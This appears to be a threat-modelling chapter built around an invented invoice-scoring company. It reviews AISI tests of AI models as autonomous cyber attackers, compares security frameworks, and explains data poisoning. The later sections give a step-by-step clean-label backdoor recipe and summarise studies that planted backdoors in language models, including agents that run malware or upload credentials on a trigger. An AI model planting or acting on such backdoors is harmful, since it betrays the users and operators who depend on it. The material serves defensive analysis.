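The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has run such an exercise on its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* begins with an attacker who can run commands on a developer's virtual machine with an ordinary researcher's permissions. The attacker wants to gain further permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI's engineers then had several AI models act as this attacker in a separate copy of the research platform.

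One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. This gives a figure for the budget part of the statement, although it excludes the staff time needed to build the test. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the automated attacker's activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

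### What research assumes and what practitioners report

A team's attacker may not have the knowledge and budget that published attacks assume. Many of those attacks use gradients, which show how the model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. To compute gradients directly, an attacker needs the model's weights or a good substitute for the model.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that attackers use much simpler tactics than computing gradients. The idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites.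 In July 2022 alone, the detector was so uncertain about some pages, about 9,000 in total, that experts needed to review them.

Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues found evasion techniques that had been known for decades in a small subset of the rest. The sample would miss pages that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would not have been uncertain about them. In their slides, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

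They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they knew about phishing. The query count alone therefore did not measure the time and skill each attack took. At the invented company, where the average customer sends 7,500 requests a month, neither 320 nor 608 queries would stand out.

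Research papers rarely measured such costs. Among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The researchers also want threat models to cover the whole system. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker must get past all of them.

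Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners what access outsiders have and compared the answers with what published attacks assume. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI filled in the anonymous questionnaire, 201 of them completely.

| Access that outsiders have | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% |
| The model and its inputs, enough for white-box evasion | 4.1% |
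| Inputs but not the model, enough for black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| Inputs and outputs, enough for most model stealing | 35.3% |

Of 16 poisoning papers reviewed, 13 altered 10–30% of the training data and three altered more. Few of the practitioners surveyed drew 10–30% of their data from public sources. About 30% used no public data, and another 20% took less than a tenth of their data from it. Query limits showed a similar mismatch between research and practice. Of 40 model-stealing papers, 25 needed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Another 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit.

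Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often overstates what attackers can do, but that all six attacks they studied are possible in practice. A low figure for outside access to training data can understate the risk of tampering. Among respondents whose finished training data was closed to outsiders, about 17% took more than half of it from public sources, where someone could have tampered with it earlier. And 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor.

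The survey relied on what respondents knew and chose to report about their own systems. Most of their companies were based in Europe or North America, and the survey measured public sources, not paid suppliers. In the invented company, supplier A provides 60% of the training data, well above the share that most poisoning papers assume, and the average customer makes 7,500 requests a month, which is in the range the survey found rare. Research assumptions about an attacker's access that seem generous for a typical respondent would therefore fit this company fairly well. A team should use its own data shares and request limits in its threat statements.

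Later papers have added arguments but little direct evidence about attackers. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of real attackers who use gradients, so they don't confirm it independently. The 2026 paper explains that such attacks are poorly suited to intrusion detectors because outsiders normally can't query the detectors and the features of network traffic constrain one another. It considers simple changes, made blindly, more practical. The point about queries doesn't apply to a public API, which outsiders can query.

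*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could work without gradients by trying random changes and keeping whichever works best. The paper assumes such an attacker and reports no observed case. If the assumption holds, lacking gradients slows an attack but does not rule it out, and the number of attempts the attacker can make becomes the important part of the description.

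### Why cost estimates age quickly

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted budgets to include human labour. AI systems can now do some of that labour, so estimates of it can quickly go out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of hacking task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted.

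These estimates are rough. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them. AISI also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, so the estimates understate what a model can do for someone willing to pay for more. In other AISI tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

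A harder test came in December 2026. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and that GPT-6.2 Astra breached it in just over five hours without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A team that had used GPT-5.6 Sol to set its attacker's budget would have judged this attack infeasible.

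The network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Ordinary criminals may also have to wait for such abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent models that anyone can download and modify matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap may not shrink steadily, since the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3, another leading model of this kind, well below the newest closed ones.

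All these tests involve breaking into computers, so they apply directly to the hacked supplier, the stolen model and the altered library. They don't show that poisoning now takes fewer records or that evasion takes fewer queries, so the invented company should update its attacker budgets separately. The entry for an intruder at supplier A needs a date and the name of the AI model behind the estimate. The entry for a customer who sends false corrections needs the number of corrections and the version of the company's own model on which the team tested them.

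## Which published frameworks to use and what each misses

The fictional invoice company has now identified twelve entry points and has a way to describe the attacker at each. Published frameworks can help it find threats it has missed, but they serve different purposes.

STRIDE per element is the diagram-based method Microsoft gave its non-experts. STRIDE-AI, by Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani, adds an analysis of how each asset can fail. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, is a catalogue of attack techniques. AI 100-2 is the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes short lists of common risks for machine learning, language models and agents (models that can act through other software). The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a US research group, has published an architectural risk analysis, which covers each component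 of a typical machine-learning system.

| Framework | What it gives the user | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE per element | A method that follows the diagram | No version number; the six threat types date from 1999 |
| STRIDE-AI | A method that follows the assets | 2021, extended in 2022 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques and case studies | Several updates a year; MITRE announced new techniques in May 2026 |
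| NIST AI 100-2 | A taxonomy | E2025, March 2025 |
| OWASP machine-learning list | Ten common risks | Draft version 0.3, 2023 |
| OWASP language-model list | Ten common risks | 2025 edition, November 2024 |
| OWASP agent list | Ten common risks | 2026 edition, December 2025 |
| Berryville analysis | 78 risks of a generic system | Version 1.0, January 2020; a separate analysis of language models, January 2024 |

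### How the two methods work

In STRIDE per element, the team takes one shape on the diagram at a time and considers only the threat types that fit it. Jaal and Bahsi's *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* lists the threats usually paired with each shape. An outside party can be a source of spoofing and repudiation. A flow can be subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, a data store to those three and repudiation, and a process to all six. Teams with large systems may prefer STRIDE per interaction, which covers only the flows that cross a trust boundary.

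The choice of shape therefore affects which threats the team considers. Jaal and Bahsi note that an earlier study of mobile health systems drew its AI model as an outside party and so left out tampering and information disclosure. Their own 2025 case study covers a healthcare system that collects readings from patients' sensors and uses a model to support medical decisions. They drew the registry of finished models as a data store and found 18 threats to the system's machine-learning parts. Eight were attacks on machine learning, such as poisoning, and ten were conventional, such as eavesdropping.

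At the invented company, the hosted model that writes explanations belongs to another firm, so the team is right to draw it as an outside party in the diagram. That shape won't prompt them to consider information disclosure, so they have to find that threat on the arrow that carries invoices to the provider.

Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, start from the assets instead. They borrow failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique for listing the ways a part can fail and the consequences of each failure. The fuller account by Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, has four steps:

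1. The people responsible for each asset list its functions.
2. Managers note which of those functions depend on other assets.
3. They identify defects that could impair each function, with the causes and effects.
4. Security analysts match these failures to STRIDE threats.

Reseller B's file is mainly meant to supply invoices like the ones customers will submit. It could fail to do so because all of B's sources are in one industry, a clerk mixes up two currencies, or a fraudster has added false invoices. Only the fraudster is an attacker, so this method also finds the careless mistakes that attack catalogues omit. It covers evaluation data too. Mauri and Damiani warn that a single altered record in the validation data, which engineers use to check a model during training, may end the training too early.

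They also redefine the six security properties behind STRIDE for machine learning, and two of their definitions leave gaps at this company. They define integrity to mean that unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information a model uses. Reseller B is authorised to add invoices, so false invoices from B would not breach it.

The framework defines a model as confidential if using it exposes nothing except its input and output. The formal definition compares a model *F*, trained on a set *f*, with a model *F′*, trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with one record *e* replaced by a random record *r*. If *F* is confidential, an observer can infer the same information about *e* from either model. This describes protection against membership inference well, but it does not cover extraction, because a customer can copy the model using only the inputs and outputs that the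 definition allows him to see.

Jaal and Bahsi also find STRIDE-AI's diagram notation non-standard and the link between the diagram and the threats unclear. They think failure analysis is hard for security staff who don't know safety engineering.

### What the catalogues and lists contain

ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, and groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024), ATLAS's techniques come from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams (people who attack a system to test it) and security groups.

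The ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *October 2021* (2021) lists 30 techniques and 15 case studies, and its *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. A security vendor's guide, Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, counts 84 and 42 by November 2025. Cunningham (2026) announced more techniques in May 2026. A threat model that cites ATLAS should give the version, so later readers know which techniques the team could have seen.

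Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level, which indicates the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The May 2026 update added a filter for these levels.

The OWASP lists are much shorter. *ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) explains that the language-model list emphasises a risk's consequences, how easy it is to exploit and how often it occurs in real applications. The researchers matched an older edition's entries to ATLAS techniques, and some pairs fit poorly. For instance, they had to place the theft of a model's hidden instructions under "Insecure Output Handling". The 2025 edition has a separate entry for stolen instructions, but model theft has lost its own entry and now comes under "Unbounded Consumption". A team that searches only the headings could conclude that OWASP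 had dropped model theft.

The Berryville analysis is closer to a reference book. It lists 78 risks across the nine components of a generic system, plus a top ten and ten system-wide risks. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* praises it as an important step but finds the long list hard to use. For example, the entries on the confidentiality of raw data and on its storage overlap, and tampering with inputs comes up repeatedly. Some entries are attacker actions, while others are consequences, such as legal trouble. Shostack calls the work "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool". He expects it to suit specialists in machine-learning security better than general engineers, and notes that someone could test this.

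### Two entry points, three frameworks

The table below applies STRIDE per element, ATLAS and the OWASP machine-learning list to reseller B's monthly file and the invented company's scoring endpoint (the API address that returns scores). "Named" means the framework has an entry that a reader could recognise without already knowing the attack.

| Entry point | Threat | STRIDE | ATLAS | OWASP machine-learning list |
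|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's file | Someone logs in as B and uploads a false file | Spoofing | Named | Only the poisoning that follows |
| B's file | A fraudster sells false invoices to B | Tampering, if the team checks who wrote the invoices | Named | Named |
| B's file | B denies having sent a bad batch | Repudiation | Missing | Missing |
| B's file | B mixes up two currencies | Missing | Missing | Missing |
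| B's file | The file fails to arrive and retraining stops | Denial of service | Missing | Missing |
| Scoring endpoint | Someone uses a stolen customer key | Spoofing | Named | Missing |
| Scoring endpoint | A fraudster rewords an invoice to lower its score | No clear category | Named | Named |
| Scoring endpoint | A customer copies the model from its scores | Information disclosure, if the team considers many answers together | Named | Named |
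| Scoring endpoint | A customer works out that an invoice was in the training data | Information disclosure, on the same condition | Named | Named |
| Scoring endpoint | A flood of requests blocks other customers | Denial of service | Named | Missing |
| Scoring endpoint | An invoice contains instructions to the hosted model | Elevation of privilege, if the team treats invoice text as a possible command | Named | Missing |
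| Scoring endpoint | A customer denies having sent an invoice | Repudiation | Missing | Missing |

ATLAS lists eight of the twelve threats, but these totals depend on which threats the table includes, so the kinds of threat each framework covers are more informative. STRIDE is strongest on stolen identities, denials and outages, which any online service could face. ATLAS and the OWASP list are strongest where an outsider uses ordinary access to mislead or copy the model. None of the three covers the currency mistake, but the failure analysis in STRIDE-AI would reveal it.

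Using OWASP's language-model list instead would change the last column. That list includes prompt injection and excessive use, so it would cover the invoice with hidden instructions and the flood of requests. But it has no entry for a reworded invoice that gets a low score.

Evasion doesn't fit clearly into any STRIDE category, because each one assumes a particular kind of wrongdoing. Jaal and Bahsi put evasion under tampering, since their attacker alters a query on its way to the model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, discuss it under spoofing the source of the images. The fraudster in the table does neither, because he writes his own invoice and sends it under his own name. A team could still file the threat under tampering, but only if it already knew about the attack.

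A copy of ATLAS kept by MISP, an open-source project for sharing threat information, includes the technique for replicating a private model. The company can add this threat to its list on that basis, but it still has to find out how many queries an attacker would need to replicate its own model.

### Objections to the frameworks

In a 2020 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack did not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks, which make small changes to an input to mislead a model, unless they had special training. Jaal and Bahsi's case study is consistent with this view. They used STRIDE to record evasion, but they also drew on descriptions of it in the NIST taxonomy and Microsoft's list of machine-learning attacks. Shostack left open whether it is better to treat the new attacks as subtypes of STRIDE or to build a separate model for them.

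Catalogues have a different weakness because they contain only what someone has reported. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) looked for attacks that ATLAS lacked, using 15 attack scenarios from ATLAS and 60 from the AI Incident Database. A larger successor, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), collected 93 threats, 26 of them from ATLAS. It reports several outside ATLAS's coverage, including theft of commercial language models through their APIs and leaks of memorised training data.

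These gaps may be smaller than they sound. ATLAS already had a general technique for copying a model through its API, so some of the "unreported" threats may be new variants of known techniques. Foundjem and colleagues used a language model to extract threats from more than 300 scientific articles, and 55 of their 93 threats came from research literature, where an attack may have worked only in a laboratory. ATLAS includes red-team demonstrations, so a technique can enter it before any criminal uses it. The objection still holds for a new kind of service. If nobody has reported an attack on an invoice-scoring model, ATLAS will have no case study for the company to use.

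Taxonomies also do not rank attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning and membership inference without stating which one should worry the invoice company more. They could hardly rank them, because the order depends on the company's data, customers and losses. The OWASP lists rank risks for applications in general. Prompt injection is at the top of the language-model list, but at this company it threatens the written explanations more directly than the scores. A team should use such rankings to decide what to examine first, then set its own priorities for fixes.

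### What tests of the methods have found

Few studies have measured what analysts find with one method and miss with another. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues wrote in *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019) that Microsoft had published no evidence that STRIDE per element was effective. They compared it with eSTRIDE, a variant that starts from the most valuable assets.

A team using eSTRIDE adds to its diagram the assets, their security goals, the priority of each goal and any protections it assumes are in place. It then follows the important assets from end to end, considering only threats to their high-priority goals and skipping any element it has assumed is protected. With ordinary STRIDE, a team lists all the threats first and sets priorities afterwards.

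Two teams, with seven industry experts in all, analysed a system that updates a vehicle's software through a phone app. Each team had three hours of training and up to six hours for the analysis.

| Result | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Threats written down | 27 | 13 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct, high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct, medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, low priority | 6 | 4 |

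The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. The STRIDE team finished about an hour early, but many of its entries, such as "The phone can be hacked", did not describe a realistic attack. The eSTRIDE team missed six correct medium- or low-priority threats. It skipped three because of eSTRIDE's shortcuts and judged the other three infeasible.

This is weak evidence for eSTRIDE. Some of the researchers had devised it, they helped select the team members, and the eSTRIDE team had an extra member, a trainee. The researchers did not repeat the study, and they acknowledge that how well each team worked together may have affected the results. The case also concerned vehicle software rather than a machine-learning pipeline.

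The result does at least support starting from the most important asset, which at the invented company is the correctness of the scores. The team could trace that asset back through training to reseller B's file. But if someone writes the assumption "B checks its sources" on the diagram and nobody verifies it, a team following eSTRIDE could skip one of the most exposed rows in the table.

Zhang and colleagues tested defences rather than analysts, applying STRIDE to a system that detects pedestrians in camera images. Their diagram of the system had 16 elements, so STRIDE's six threat types gave 96 combinations. They rated the likelihood of six as high, and five of those concerned the source of the raw images or the flow that brings them in. They then chose defences and attacked the system with and without them.

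They measured the share of pedestrians the system missed, averaged over several false-alarm rates. These results are for pedestrians who were mostly visible and more than 50 pixels tall.

| Condition | Missed without defences | Missed with defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoning, with a 10% chance of moving each pedestrian label | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| One evasion attack (fast gradient sign method) | 35.6% | 14.9% |
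| Two evasion attacks combined | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences reduced accuracy somewhat in normal use and helped considerably under attack. But the experiment does not show that STRIDE led to better choices. Poisoning and evasion were already well known, and a team could have picked the same defences from a research survey. In some tests, two of the training defences on their own did as well as or better than the full set. Testing the method would require a second team that chose its defences without STRIDE.

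Jaal and Bahsi came closer to testing the analysis itself by asking four experts to review their results. All four agreed that the 18 threats were relevant, but they named omissions. One wanted more on privilege escalation, human error, rogue employees and physical attacks, another mentioned insiders, and a third raised backdoors. Jaal and Bahsi replied that these were not specific to machine learning, but accepted that some deserved another look. Their reply is unconvincing for backdoors, which an attacker can plant through training data. The experts came from the researchers' own professional networks. They also saw a finished list, so the review does not show how many threats they would have found themselves.

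The evidence for STRIDE-AI is similarly limited, since Mauri and Damiani illustrate it with one renewable-energy company. A single case can show that a method is usable, but not that people find more threats with it than with another method. Jedrzejewski and colleagues report that no agreed benchmark exists for judging threat models. They plan to build one and use it to test a tool that drafts threat models with a language model. In an early trial, they gave ChatGPT vague instructions and a description of a simple application, and got back a request to choose between OWASP and ATLAS.

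### Which duties are legal

These frameworks are voluntary unless a customer's contract requires one. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is law, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest conditions short of a ban. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include protections against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the model and attacks on confidentiality. The Article does not require a particular framework, so providers can choose how to find these threats.

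Most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The invented company probably falls outside Article 15, because Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. That could change if the company began selling its scores to lenders for judging sole traders. Invoices also often contain names and addresses. If the company handles personal data under EU law, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation already requires security appropriate to the risk.

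### How to choose a combination

The evidence is too thin to pick a single best framework, but the gaps in the comparison suggest a rule. A team should use one method to cover the whole diagram and one list to supply the attacks that the method won't suggest, and then fill in the rest:

1. Apply STRIDE per element to the whole diagram. If time is short, start with the most valuable asset, as in eSTRIDE, and return to the skipped elements later.
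2. Add the OWASP list that fits the model's output: the machine-learning list for labels and scores, the language-model list for text, and the agent list if the model can take actions.
3. Look up the most exposed entry points in ATLAS, and record the version and the maturity of each technique.
4. Use the failure analysis from STRIDE-AI on each source of training data, to catch mistakes as well as attacks.

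The team can use the NIST taxonomy's terms throughout, and the Berryville analysis is useful background for the system's designers. A meeting on any further framework is worthwhile only if it is likely to reveal a threat that would lead the team to change a defence.

Under this rule, the invented company would use STRIDE for the whole diagram, the machine-learning list for the scoring model and the language-model list for the explanation service. It can leave out the agent list as long as the hosted model only returns text. It should start its ATLAS search with reseller B's file and the scoring endpoint, and its failure analysis should cover supplier A, reseller B, firm C's labels and the customers' corrections.

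## How bad data from a supplier changes a model, and how to check for it

The invented invoice company can learn from catalogues such as ATLAS that someone could poison its model through reseller B's monthly file. It also needs to know what B could change, how a changed record alters a score, and how many changed records an attack takes.

### What a supplier can alter

A supplier can change the content of its records, their labels if it provides them, which records it selects, and when it sends them. These changes can make the model worse at everything (general degradation), make it wrong on chosen cases such as one business's invoices (a targeted error), or give it a backdoor that responds to a trigger. The examples in this table are invented.

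| What changes | General degradation | Targeted error | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | B garbles the totals on a third of its invoices | A business planning a fraud first sells B hundreds of honest invoices | A seller puts a chosen phrase on honest invoices |
| Labels | Firm C's staff label at random | C marks one business's frauds as legitimate | C marks frauds as legitimate if they contain a chosen phrase |
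| Selection | B sends invoices from a single industry | B leaves out every known fraud by one business | B leaves out the frauds that contain a chosen phrase |
| Timing | B sends old invoices as new ones | B sends altered records hours before training, too late for a review | B adds the trigger records just before the planned fraud |

Timing mostly helps the other changes succeed. Selection is the hardest to spot in individual records. If B withholds fraudulent invoices that contain a certain phrase, every invoice it delivers is real and correctly labelled, but the model learns to treat the phrase as a sign that an invoice is legitimate.

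General degradation is the easiest to notice. According to the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who simply flips labels may need to control a large percentage of the training data to ruin a model, and the damage shows up in standard measures such as accuracy. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers filled spam with long runs of words from legitimate email, which made the filter block legitimate messages. A fraudster would gain little from general degradation, because the company would withdraw a model that was failing everywhere.

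Targeted errors suit the attacker better. An attacker who wants low scores for a whole group, such as all invoices from one trade, needs more records for a larger group. The taxonomy calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

There are few real cases. Besides the Tay chatbot, the taxonomy lists attackers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone who submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify them. All three targets kept learning from new material after release. None of the attackers was a paid data supplier, so the evidence for the threat from reseller B comes from experiments rather than known incidents.

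### One backdoor, step by step

Researchers published the first backdoor attack of this kind in 2017. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen.

A supplier who controlled both text and labels could do the same with invoices by adding a phrase to fraudulent ones and labelling them legitimate. A reviewer who read one of them might notice that the label was wrong. A fraudster who sells invoices to reseller B doesn't have this option, because firm C decides the labels. He needs a clean-label backdoor, in which every label is correct:

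1. He chooses a trigger that other invoices almost never contain, such as the payment note "QX-7741 settled net".
2. He sets up a small business and makes real sales. Its invoices contain the trigger along with features that often accompany fraud, such as a new bank account, a round total and a demand for payment the same day.
3. He sells the invoices to B, which passes them on. Firm C finds that the goods arrived and correctly labels the invoices legitimate.
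4. At first the model gives these invoices high scores because they look suspicious. Training lowers the scores to match the labels. The trigger is what sets these invoices apart from real frauds, so the model comes to treat it as strong evidence of honesty.
5. The new model passes its evaluation. Even if some of his invoices end up in the test set, the model scores them low and the labels agree.
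6. He sends a false invoice containing the trigger to one of the company's customers, and it gets a low score.

A much simpler model than a language model shows why the honest invoices should look suspicious. Suppose it calculates the fraud score *p* like this:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(-z)),   where z = s + v*t
```

Here *s* is the evidence from the rest of the invoice, *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and *v* is the weight the model gives the trigger, which starts at 0. After each training record with label *y* (1 for fraud, 0 for legitimate), training changes *v* by −*η*(*p* − *y*)*t*. The learning rate *η* sets how far each record moves the weights.

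An ordinary invoice has *t* = 0, so it doesn't change *v*. Each of the fraudster's honest invoices has *y* = 0 and *t* = 1, so it lowers *v* by *ηp*. One that the model scores at 0.9 therefore lowers *v* nine times as much as one it scores at 0.1. Once *v* reaches about −3.6, a false invoice with *t* = 1 that would have scored 0.9 scores 0.2.

In this simple model, adding more clean invoices never pushes *v* back up, so the attack depends on the number of poisoned records, not their share of the data. A language model has no separate weight for each phrase, so training on clean data also changes the parameters that respond to the trigger, which can weaken the backdoor.

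### How many poisoned records an attack needs

Early work on large datasets measured poison as a share of the training data and examined whether an outsider could control that share. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that doing so could be cheap. Datasets such as LAION-400M are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning because the list's maintainer and its later users see different content.

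For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in any one of the ten datasets studied, depending on the dataset. The attacker could not have changed the captions.

A second attack, frontrunning, targets datasets made from regular snapshots of a website. Wikipedia's snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out to the minute when it would copy a given page. If the attacker made a malicious edit just before then, the snapshot would keep it even if someone corrected the page a few minutes later. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They warned the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks they recommended.

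Two years later, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested whether the share of poisoned data was the right measure (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and the researchers also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data for each configuration and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

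Every poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to train the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To measure the effect, the researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its answers. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

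The rise exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had needed 0.1% of that data, a share used in earlier research, the attacker would have had to write about 260 million tokens.

Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to make the same switch, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

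#### What the study left open

Davies and Gal (2025), two of the paper's authors, write in a summary with the same title that 250 documents can be enough regardless of model size or the amount of training data. The experiments support this only for models of up to 13 billion parameters and for simple behaviours. The figure of 250 is not a precise threshold, because the researchers tested no number between 100 and 250.

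The study also left open whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In its small test, the backdoor almost disappeared after the poisoned Pythia models were trained further on German questions with English answers. Souly and colleagues also found that clean training weakened the Pythia backdoor slowly, but brought a backdoor in Meta's Llama 3.1 close to zero when 100,000 clean examples followed the poisoned ones. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), which studied a poisoned model that misclassifies security alerts, a task close to fraud scoring, is therefore too general in saying that continued training on clean data is insufficient to remove a backdoor.

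#### Follow-ups in 2026

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the 250-document result makes attacks on data pipelines more plausible, but objects that writing gibberish is much simpler than harmful actions such as finding private data and sending it out, and that the tested models were far smaller than the leading ones. Two experiments in autumn 2026 dealt with the first objection by planting harmful actions instead of gibberish.

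*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shares two authors with the 2025 study. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, to plant a backdoor that would make the models download and run an attacker's program. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. In the largest model, the backdoor survived all three stages of clean training.

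When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing the word "anthropic", the 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks. The attack succeeded more often on larger models, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Some attacks still worked when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, though the researchers ran each of these low-dose tests only once. That share is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the 250 documents.

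The other experiment is closer to the invoice company's situation because it poisoned fine-tuning data. In *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker publishes an agent that uploads the user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026. Across 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the researchers' standard of 90% success, and success became common only from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model often misbehaved even without the trigger.

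Chance also affected how well the attack worked. Near the threshold, four training runs on identical data ended with attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%, although their training losses, the usual measure of how well training went, were almost the same. A company that tests an attack once and sees it fail could therefore wrongly conclude that the attack doesn't work.

### Why 250 may be the wrong number for this company

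All these experiments point to counting poisoned records, but the count ranges from under 100 to about 1,000. The invented company's number could be outside that range, for several reasons:

- The 250 documents trained a model from scratch, whereas the company fine-tunes a finished one.
- Each of those documents contained hundreds of tokens of the planted behaviour. An invoice has a single label, so it may teach the model less.
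- Making a fraudulent invoice look legitimate is a subtler change than making a model write gibberish.
- According to NIST, clean-label backdoors like the fraudster's typically need more poisoned examples.
- The learning rate matters, as it does in the simple model. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Souly and colleagues needed only 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest.
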